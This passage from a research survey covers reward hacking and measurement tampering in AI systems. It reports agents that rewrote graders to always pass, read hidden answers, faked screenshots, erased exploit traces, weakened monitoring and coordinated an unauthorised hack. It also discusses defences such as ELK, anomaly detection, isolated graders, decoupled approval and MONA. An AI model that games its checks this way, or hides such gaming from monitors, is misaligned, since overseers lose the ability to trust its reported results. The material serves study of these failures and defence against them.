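More sensors would help against many of these plans, and the authors recommend having plenty of independent ones, but they advise against relying on them for two reasons. First, enough sensors to defeat one system might fail against a more sophisticated one, and the authors want a method that works even in the worst case. Second, they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which would still be searching for plans that get past the sensors.

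A made-up example shows why the search makes this hard. Suppose 10,000 bad plans fool the first camera, and each further sensor exposes nine in ten of the rest. After four more sensors, one bad plan remains. A random choice among all the plans would almost never pick it, but the search will if it looks better than the honest plans. The example also overstates how much the extra sensors help, because a plan that fools one sensor may well fool another.

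A guard who visits the vault and writes a report is also a sensor. Christiano and colleagues worry about a vault that incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. The owner would read a false report, but the clean-instrument test would expose it, since a guard who had not been incapacitated would report the truth.

### What narrow elicitation leaves out

The report covers only what it calls *narrow* elicitation. The reporter has to answer questions that already mean something to the person asking, in cases where anyone who understood the events would agree on the answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, whether the diamond is still in the room is a narrow question. If somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, the same question is a borderline case, which the report sets aside.

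The reporter also doesn't have to explain events for which the person has no concepts, and may attribute them to chance. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. If Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7, the reporter may call this random, because Alice had no better explanation. But if she asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", the reporter would be clearly wrong to say that he gave this answer because he learned it at school.

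This limit excludes much of what people usually mean by manipulation. A person who looks at a forecast of their own life a day from now can check that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but they can't necessarily tell whether someone has talked them into a position they wouldn't endorse, or swayed their emotions in a way that will change their later conclusions. People often change their minds for reasons they can't trace, so a narrow reporter may treat the result of a careful manipulation campaign as noise. Christiano and colleagues say they won't ask the AI to reveal "anything at all about subtle manipulation".

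Their examples mostly concern what a person comes to value or how they reason, but a false statement of fact can be different. For example, whether the card network requires merchants to round fees down has a definite answer. An honest narrow reporter could give that answer if the system knew the rule and the reviewer thought to ask. The exclusion therefore covers only cases of belief manipulation in which the person couldn't identify the trick by asking a question they already understand.

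The appendix proposes handling the cases it excludes by comparing possible futures. Suppose a marketer who wants the world full of paperclips skilfully chooses a ten-second advert, and five years after watching it a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. But before watching, they would have been indifferent between this advert and many others. If the AI predicts what the person would conclude after each advert, nearly all of these future selves will think poorly of the paperclip plan, so the one who saw the chosen advert stands out. The AI can then discount that self's conclusion without explaining, or even detecting, how the advert worked.

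This requires an AI that can reason about a manipulator's options roughly as well as the manipulator can. It also requires reliable answers about futures that never happen, which Christiano and colleagues concede may be an open problem even if narrow elicitation succeeds. An unusual future can also be uncorrupted. If people stayed sane in only one of many possible atmospheres, an average over all of them would favour madness. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They call the proposal their current best guess.

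A related appendix considers an AI that finds it easier to make people pleased with its work than to do the work well. The proposed remedy is to have people outside a possible future judge it, so the AI gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please. The basic SmartVault already works this way. Its owner rates the forecast before the vault acts, so a plan to persuade the owner next week doesn't raise the rating unless the forecast video is itself persuasive. If the owner instead trusted whatever people in the forecast said about their lives, the AI could again gain by manipulating those people.

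The appendix on data errors also briefly discusses persuasion. The critic that looks for mistaken labels could mislead people, since a sufficiently sophisticated AI might make a person doubt anything. The authors hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, but they don't work out the details.

### Four separate assumptions

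The SmartVault makes its point most clearly when four claims hold together:

- *The evaluator is competent.* Given a true picture of what happened, the owner would judge it correctly.
- *The plan is too complex to follow.* The owner can't work out from the actions and the video what will happen to the diamond.
- *The system knows the truth.* The predictor represents the fact that the owner is missing.
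- *A search chooses the plan.* The system compares predicted results, and doesn't simply repeat behaviour that earned reward in the past.

A real system can satisfy any one of these assumptions without the others. The vault's owner needs very little competence, because one truthful "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if the owner doesn't understand how the tampering worked. But if a code reviewer doesn't know how the payments function should treat negative amounts, an accurate description of the faulty line might mean nothing to them. An honest reporter can supply missing information, but a reviewer who lacks expertise also needs help using it.

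The vault scenario also differs from cruder failures because the plan is so complex. The vault's owner could study it for as long as they liked and still not know what it would do. An agent that makes a test program always report a match has tampered with the measurement, but anyone who read the changed line would understand it, so a reviewer would miss the tampering only by not reading it.

The claim that the predictor knows what the video conceals is stronger for some facts than for others. Suppose a robber makes the camera repeat an old recording and only later decides whether to take the diamond. To forecast the video, the predictor has to represent the switch to the old recording, but after that it can forecast every frame without knowing where the diamond is. The report uses a similar robber as an objection to a different proposal, which rewards a reporter for answering early. Such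 a reporter could say that the diamond is safe as soon as it was clear that the owner would believe so. An owner who wants to avoid plans that involve this kind of tampering may only need to ask whether the video shows what is really happening. But a system can predict the evidence perfectly without having worked out every fact that the evidence conceals. For example, a coding agent whose repair fails on refunds may never have represented the failure.

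Search and training on rewards can also produce the same bad plan in different ways. An agent trained on rewards normally has to stumble on an exploit, or something close to it, before training can favour it. The vault can carry out a tampering plan the first time its search finds one, even if nobody has ever rewarded tampering. In the forum discussion of a follow-up post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano said he imagines a system that literally tries out possible actions on its predictor, and that the difficulty comes from this search. He thought an agent trained directly on rewards was "probably not very different", but said he had given that case less thought. The 2021 report likewise extends the problem to any trained system that has acquired useful knowledge, but that extension is about how to get the knowledge out and doesn't show that a reward-trained agent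 would come up with the vault's plans.

### The 2022 version: the normal reason for the image

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the vault, the cameras and the predictor but no longer trains a reporter to answer questions. Christiano starts from situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. He then looks for an explanation of how the predictor's inner workings lead it to forecast that appearance, and calls this explanation the *normal reason*. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, the test is whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

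Normally the image stays the same because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. Christiano considers three robberies that leave the image unchanged and break this explanation:

- A robber tampers with the camera, which then no longer records light from the diamond.
- A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way.
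- A robber leaves a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. The arrangement of atoms is unchanged, but only because somebody rebuilt it after a huge disturbance.

The atom-perfect replica is a harder case than the fake. An untampered camera shows the same picture, and no scale or microscope can find a difference, so an extra reading would help only if it recorded the swap. The replica is a failure only if the owner wanted the original diamond rather than any identical one, and in that case no measurement made after the swap can reveal the failure. The normal-reason test catches all three robberies because it depends on what caused the picture, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish a tampered camera from a deceptive object.

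Christiano allows for some undetected tampering in the training examples. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90 per cent of them because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9 per cent because a familiar defence worked, and in 0.1 per cent because of tampering. The developers don't know which reasons are good, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.5 per cent of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5 per cent of cases must include the first two but can leave out tampering. If a new image depends on a reason that such a set can leave out, the system treats the image as suspicious.

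An effective new defence would look just as suspicious, because it doesn't appear in the training examples either. Christiano suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With a new defence, both readings still come from the diamond being safe. If a robber tampers with each sensor separately, the readings don't share that cause. The method would trace the two readings back to the point where their causes meet. A fake with the right weight might be harder to catch this way than tampering, since both readings would come from one object on the plate.

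The commenter Vaniver objected that important tasks usually require unusual reasons. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for a different one. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, pointed out that the explanation concerns the predictor and not the diamond. The predictor might have a slightly wrong notion of objects staying in place that works on every training example but still produces normal-looking forecasts after a theft. Christiano couldn't construct a concrete case and doubted that one was possible. The dispute was hard to settle because he didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

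Under the new method, the owner no longer evaluates a reporter's answers, so a misleading answer can't win approval for a plan, but somebody still has to supply examples in which the diamond really is safe. The post also concedes that the models of 2022 posed hard problems in detecting unusual causes but no hard cases of the original problem. It recommends detecting unusual causes as the better target for experiments.

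### The delusion box

An older thought experiment leaves out the human evaluator altogether. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied idealised agents based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no real computer could run. They put a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

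o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can reprogram it to show anything at all.

Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. An agent that maximises reward will, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set that part to the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the box being real, and expects an average reward of r̄ without it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

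P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If its average reward is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. An agent with a goal defined by its observations will also use the box, since it can often fake the right observations faster than it can bring them about. So will an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly, because the box lets it make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

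In the small model, the delusion box is pure sensor tampering, with *M* under the agent's direct control. Like the SmartVault scenario, it assumes that the agent comes to know about the box and chooses by comparing predicted results. It doesn't need an incomprehensible plan or a competent person who lacks a crucial fact. The agent corrupts its own observations, so it risks the loss of information that Everitt and colleagues point out. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser avoids this by faking only its reward, but the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see dangers.

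*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* offers one reply to the delusion box, which is to define what an agent values in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that values a diamond in its model gains nothing by painting one on its camera. The approach needs an accurate model, but an agent without one has simpler problems, such as the risk of shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

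The SmartVault's owner would like to use the same remedy and rate plans by what happens to the diamond in the predictor's model. That requires finding the diamond in a model that may contain nothing a person would recognise as one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 report, identifies this problem of learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

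## Tampering with the measurement

An AI system can tamper with a measurement only if its actions can affect the instrument and it finds a change that raises the reading. Training will then favour tampering if it raises the score more easily than doing the task does. These conditions were rarely all true for chat models, but they often are for agents that edit files and run programs.

### Why agents can tamper and chat models mostly couldn't

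A chat model acts only by writing text. When a person rates an answer, the text may contain a fault that the rater misses or an argument that misleads the rater, but the text can't alter the form where the rater records a verdict or the program that adds up the ratings. A chat model therefore normally lacks the path shown in the diagram of the payments example, which runs from the agent's action through the instrument to the score.

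A coding agent may be able to tamper with the test suite that checks its work, since the tests are often files on the machine where it works. The test suite plays the same role as the vault's camera. But a camera is separate from what it films, while a test program has to run the agent's code to check it. If both run in the same process, the submitted code can change how the test program behaves, even if the agent has no permission to edit the test file.

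Tampering is likely to be more common on harder tasks, because honest attempts at them succeed less often. Suppose that honest attempts at a difficult repair pass the tests 5 per cent of the time, while attempts that alter the tests pass 90 per cent of the time. An agent that tries both equally often gets eighteen of every nineteen passes by tampering, so training strongly favours tampering. If honest attempts instead pass 95 per cent of the time, they pass slightly more often than tampering does, and training favours the real work.

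### What models learn when hacking pays

In 2024, Denison and colleagues studied whether milder forms of gaming could lead to tampering, and found that their models generalised from flattery to editing their own reward. Quan and colleagues summarise the result as a progression, under stronger optimisation pressure, from gaming an evaluation to tampering directly with the reward. Only the last stage is sensor tampering, because scoring the model with an unedited copy of the reward code would remove what it gained by editing but not what it gained by flattering a rater.

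In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking in production training environments, which developers use to train models for release. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that learning to hack rewards drastically increased other unwanted behaviour. The models deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

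A remedy called *inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in it. It also doesn't fix the measurement, because a model with permission to alter its tests still gets a score that its work didn't earn. The developers still have to find out which scores they can trust.

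These results concern what happens after a model has learned to hack, so they don't show how often agents tamper. The routes can be hard to separate even when a model writes down its plan. Rogero reproduces three notes that OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning during training:

- One model planned to read a value that the test was holding, which is copying an answer.
- Another noticed that the tests only called the main function and checked that it returned, so it planned to return at once without doing the work. That exploits a blind spot, because the tests stay as they were.
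- Another planned to make a verification function always return "true". If that function belonged to the checker, this is tampering. If it was part of the program the model had been asked to write, the tests were intact and simply trusted the wrong thing.

### How o3 cheated in METR's tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 hacked its score in 0.7 per cent of HCAST runs and roughly 30 per cent of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run.

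The gap fits the conditions for tampering fairly well. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to find a way around it and may also have prompted the model to look for one. But METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software connecting the model to its tools was different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the visible scoring function contributed.

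Two of METR's published examples are clear cases of tampering. In one, o3's submission changed the comparison between its output and the correct answer so that the two always counted as equal. In the other, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave a perfect score. A clean copy of the evaluator, run separately from the submitted code, would have failed both submissions.

A third example combines tampering with exploiting a blind spot. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time it properly, which is tampering. Fixing the timing might not lower the score, though, because returning a finished answer takes almost no time. Returning that answer exploited a blind spot, because the scorer tested the program only where the answer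 was available. A trial run elsewhere would reveal the fault, since the program would have to do the calculation at its ordinary speed.

METR counts all of this as reward hacking, along with cases in which o3 simply obtained a stored answer. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were on the machine and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts too, though it acknowledges that it isn't clear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. The 0.7 per cent figure therefore can't be used as a rate of tampering.

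The figure may also understate how often models hack. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected unusually high scores by hand, then read every run of the tasks where they had found a hack. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a hacked run's score doesn't stand out. There, METR had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught the same two hacks, the model that read transcripts caught two more, and the search for high scores caught one other.

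METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat. On one task it ran the model twenty times with each of five prompts and counted how often the first response contained a plan to hack the score.

| What the prompt added | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| An instruction to keep to the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to hack the reward | 70% |
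| A claim that the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With twenty runs each, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is two runs, which could easily be chance. An instruction of this kind doesn't make the scorer harder to access or the task easier. Pay depended on scores for the people who attempted METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who hacked a score in the way the models did. A few started their clocks late, which is also tampering, though METR says this was rare.

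Models receive no reward for their scores on METR's evaluations. METR attributes the tampering to habits learned in training, where similar tasks did carry rewards. All these figures therefore show what the models had learned to do, and only indirectly how much tampering occurred during training.

### The 2026 figures, and how little of them is clearly tampering

Cheating became common enough in 2026 to make some measurements unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

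| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the lowest figure, which may understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded if it had done the work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out left METR with no data for some of the long tasks, where the model had cheated so often, and those tasks matter most for measuring a long horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

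METR defines cheating here as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its two examples are an agent that used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and one that extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. Neither agent altered a measurement. A clean copy of the tests would give the same result, and only tests that the agent hadn't seen would show whether it could do the task. If an agent uses its knowledge of the hidden tests to write code that passes only those tests, it is also exploiting a blind spot.

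The same is true of several other large figures from 2026. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of MirrorCode, which asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in about 80 per cent of its attempts. It mainly tried to steal the grading rubric. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful runs.

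Some counts include tampering but don't separate it from other cheating. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks, a figure given in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents hacked the evaluation "or otherwise cheated", as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) puts it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 10.2 per cent for runs that bypassed the verifier in another benchmark, SWE-Marathon. A bypass could mean that the agent altered the verifier or that it exploited a flaw in an unaltered one.

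| Evidence | Reported rate | What the rate counts | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | 0.7% of runs | Altered scorers, stored answers and other hacks | Mixed |
| Opus 4.6 on early MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts | Attempted hacks, including theft of the grading rubric | Mainly reading the answers |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successes | Retrieval of known solutions | Reading the answers |
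| Hardest tasks in METR's risk report | 16% of successes | Hacked evaluations and other cheating | Mixed |
| SWE-Marathon | 10.2% of runs | Bypassed verifiers | Unclear |

Quan and colleagues come closest to counting tampering separately. Their collection of transcripts has a category for models that overwrite the code computing their reward, and 334 of the 5,021 items in their main test of detectors fall into it. That share depends on which transcripts the researchers collected, some of which came from models that people had deliberately led to cheat, so it doesn't measure how often models tamper. The count also leaves out modified tests, which Quan and colleagues group with hard-coded answers and stolen answer keys.

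The collection is more useful for showing how easy this kind of tampering is to detect. Four of the six models that Quan and colleagues tested as detectors correctly classified 98 to almost 100 per cent of the items in the reward-tampering category. They correctly classified only 54 to 72 per cent of the items where the agent had interfered with the surrounding software, for example by changing a time limit, though there were at most 43 such items. They also did worse on long records of agents using tools than on other material. Detectors may therefore be less reliable for a company whose agents work for hours, even if they easily recognise an overwritten grading function in a short transcript.

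Agents also interfere with checks during ordinary use. Rogero describes a review of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review and agents that lied about having succeeded. Transluce found high rates of both and judged nearly 2 per cent of the sessions severe. Weakening a review process is tampering if that process produces the measurement, but the severe cases also include lies, which manipulate the evaluator's beliefs.

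*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* mentions an agent from METR's risk report that designed an exploit to erase itself after running, so that a check of the files would find nothing. This is tampering combined with an attempt to hide it. Another agent created a fake screenshot. If the evaluator's procedure treats screenshots as readings, that agent forged a measurement. If the agent only attached the screenshot to its report, the screenshot is a false statement, and the right test would be to use a fresh judge who never saw it.

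In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero lists a Cursor report that found they do, except for GPT models, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench, which found the same except for Claude models. The benchmark SpecBench found that more capable models hack less. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts as hacking, since more capable models need to special-case tests less often but are better able to break into them. The evidence on task difficulty is more consistent.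 METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which behave well on standard tasks may hack the harder variants.

### Putting the grader out of reach

The most direct fix is to remove the agent's access to the measuring instrument. Incident-Arena, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, takes this approach. It gives an agent an hour to repair a live application, such as an online shop's software, after the designers have introduced a fault. The agent works in its own container. It can query the application's performance figures and logs through a read-only interface, but it has no access to the grading files. A proxy blocks sites that host source code, where the agent might look for a solution.

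Grading starts only after the agent has stopped. As new traffic arrives, the grader spends three minutes measuring response times, error rates and the share of requests that succeed. It compares these with limits derived earlier from a healthy copy of the application. Then it restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent has stayed within its permissions and left protected data alone. If any evidence is missing or malformed, the agent fails. Otherwise, an agent could benefit from destroying a reading it couldn't improve.

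Isolation doesn't remove blind spots. An agent that can't alter the performance figures can still change the application they describe. If it shuts off most of the traffic, the remaining requests may succeed quickly, and accurate measurements will show a healthy service. Fu and colleagues added their second set of checks to catch shortcuts like this. They also had other agents try to cheat on each task before using it, but this misses any shortcuts those agents don't try.

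The barriers meant to prevent tampering can also fail. Rogero describes agents that search for leaked answers, then decode a test's source code, then turn to copies on other sites when someone blocks the first route. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents looked for other commands with the same effect. Sources generally agree that tests which are harder to exploit reduce hacking, according to Rogero, but more capable models find more ways to exploit them, and blocking every way is usually not feasible.

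Many developers prefer to detect tampering and penalise it. METR warned in a 2025 report that penalising what a monitor catches also rewards hacks that the monitor can't see. It suggested using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function, so that the exploit no longer raises the score and the model has less to gain from hiding it. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught so much open misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave far less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

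### Approval that the action can't corrupt

Some sources of feedback can't be isolated from the system being trained. For example, if the feedback comes from a person who uses the system every day, the system's actions will always reach that person. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, asked how to train an agent that can influence every source of feedback. They proposed having the agent take one action and get feedback about another.

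The feedback in their method is approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action would be in the current situation, taking its later consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest approval at each step. In ordinary training, the supervisor judges the action the agent has just taken. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second, which the paper calls the query. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to choose the query action, depending on the supervisor's answer.

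A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press it. In decoupled training, the action being evaluated is chosen independently of the action the agent takes. If the agent currently presses the button a fifth of the time, this adds an average of 2 points to feedback about either action. Feedback about working then averages 3 and feedback about the button averages 2, so the agent learns to work.

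The general argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query is. If δ(s, k) is the true approval of query *k* in situation *s*, and tampering has led to a new situation s′, the agent receives

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where c(s′) depends on what the agent did and not on what it asked. The training step moves the policy in the direction (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇log π(k | s), in which π(k | s) is the probability that the policy gives to *k*. Because the agent draws the action and the query independently, the average contribution of the second term is the average of c(s′) times the average of ∇log π(k | s). The latter is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must sum to one and can't all rise together. On average the agent therefore learns exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted approval.

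Decoupled approval's main attraction is that the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues tested it in REALab, the simulated world built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. The supervisor in these experiments was a program that always gave correct approval.

Real tampering often breaks the assumption about equal additions. A doctored test program that always reports success replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. If pressing the button replaced every answer with 10, feedback about working would average 2.8 and feedback about the button 2, so the agent would still learn to work, but from a weaker signal. An edited test file, however, stays edited, so every query gets the same answer and the agent learns nothing until someone restores the file.

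Tampering is worse when it raises feedback about itself more than feedback about other actions. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 points only to feedback about the button. An agent that presses it a fifth of the time gets average feedback of 2 for the button and 1 for working, so decoupled training pushes it to press more often. A system that persuaded its supervisor to like a particular kind of tampering would have the same effect.

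Decoupling also requires judging an action that nobody has carried out. A reviewer could perhaps do this for a proposed edit to the payments function, but a test program has to run the edit first. The company could run the proposed code in a separate, clean copy of the system, but it would then be relying on isolation again.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Tampering often pays only later. An agent that edits a test file gains nothing until the tests run, and ordinary reinforcement learning will reinforce the edit because it leads to the later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards. A MONA agent in situation *s* chooses the action *a* that maximises

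rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step. It gets no credit for a step that pays off in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

One of their experiments is a simple version of the vault's camera problem. An agent moves blocks around a grid, and its reward depends on a camera that it can cover. The designers want it to score with one block, but it can earn more by covering the camera and then scoring twice. An untouched camera would expose this strategy, so the strategy is plainly tampering.

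Suppose each score is worth 1 and blocking the camera is worth nothing in itself. An ordinary agent gets a total of 2 if it blocks the camera and 1 if it doesn't, so it blocks the camera. For a MONA agent, blocking the camera is worth only the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no use in a blocked camera won't approve of blocking it, but will give some approval to a move that brings a block closer to its goal, so the agent makes that move. The overseer doesn't have to know that a blocked camera allows a second score. In the experiments, ordinary training led to tampering and MONA did not.

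Another experiment trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned one reward for correct tests and another when its code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and much better on the separate ones. This case lies between tampering and exploiting a blind spot. The model never altered a finished test, but the designers let it write the tests used to measure its code, and it wrote tests whose results barely depended on the code's quality.

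Farquhar and colleagues also use causal influence diagrams to prove which parts of the process an agent has an incentive to control. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current situation, its immediate reward and the approval of its current action. The incentive to control approval is still a problem, because the agent can gain by convincing the overseer that a bad action is good.

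For the same reason, MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes a single step. If the scorer runs a submission as soon as it arrives, o3's submission that made every comparison come out equal would tamper with the test and earn the reward in the same step, and MONA would reinforce it. MONA would help against an agent that edits the test file in one step and runs the tests in another, provided the overseer doesn't approve of the edit and judges it without looking at what it led to. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return, because a good score after the edit made the edit look like a good decision.

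An agent trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can foresee, so it will miss good strategies that no person would have thought of, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues think the risks from today's systems are too limited to justify this loss, and they don't recommend training current models with MONA. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

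## Outputs the evaluator cannot check

An agent can exploit an evaluator's blind spot without access to the measuring instrument, so training can produce this behavior even in a system that has no concept of being judged.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people without expert knowledge could train simulated robots and game-playing programs by comparing short clips of their behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

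The robot exploits a blind spot of a working camera. The case resembles the diamond vault, because a person relies on a camera that shows success when there is none. But an untouched camera in the same position would record the same picture, so the clean-instrument test doesn't change the score. The robot also sends no message, and a fresh judge who watches the clip makes the same mistake. Only an extra reading, such as a side view, reveals the space between the hand and the object.

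Blocking the view with the hand differs from putting a picture in front of the lens, which Everitt and colleagues count as tampering, because the hand belongs in the scene. A real grasp also brings the hand close to the object and may partly hide it. The image still depends on the positions of the hand and object in the usual way, but a flat image from one angle never contained much information about depth. OpenAI fixed the problem without moving the camera, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped people estimate depth.

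The robot started with random movements and could learn this without understanding cameras or people. Suppose one clip in a hundred early in training showed the hand in front of the object, and one in ten thousand showed a real grasp. If people couldn't tell the two apart, they would have rewarded a hundred false grasps for each real one.

### How training finds what nobody checks

Training reinforces two outputs equally if they get the same score. Which one becomes common then depends on how often the system already produces each. Good work is usually harder to produce than work that merely looks good, so if the evaluator scores them the same, the work that merely looks good is more likely to become common.

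*AI Finds A Way* retells a case in which a system found an easier solution that people could not see. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. Maps leave out most of the detail in a photograph, so the system hid that detail in the map as a faint pattern of pixels and read it back afterwards. Black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although that part of the map looked plain grey. The map looked ordinary, and the final photograph matched the original.

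An evaluator can miss a fault for three different reasons:

- *Missing observations.* The evaluator never receives the information that would reveal the fault. This was the problem with the robot hand.
- *Too little time or skill.* The information is there, but the evaluator can't make use of it, like the reviewer who reads the faulty refund code and sees nothing wrong.
- *An incomplete rubric.* The evaluator could easily judge the missing quality, but the score doesn't include it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, because the game awards points for targets.

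A second camera would have helped with the robot hand but not with CoastRunners, where anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing.

### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when people see only part of what happened. Let *s* be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its true value to the person. The person sees only an observation o = O(s), and different histories can produce the same observation. From *o* the person forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and then judges the attempt by its average value under that belief:

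V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all possible histories *s*.

The person's choices between observations follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with this apparent value in place of the true one. Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so it takes their choices as evidence about *s* itself. With enough comparisons it learns

G_obs(s) = V(O(s)),

up to a constant. If J(π) is the average true value of the attempts that a policy π produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs, then training maximises J_obs instead of J.

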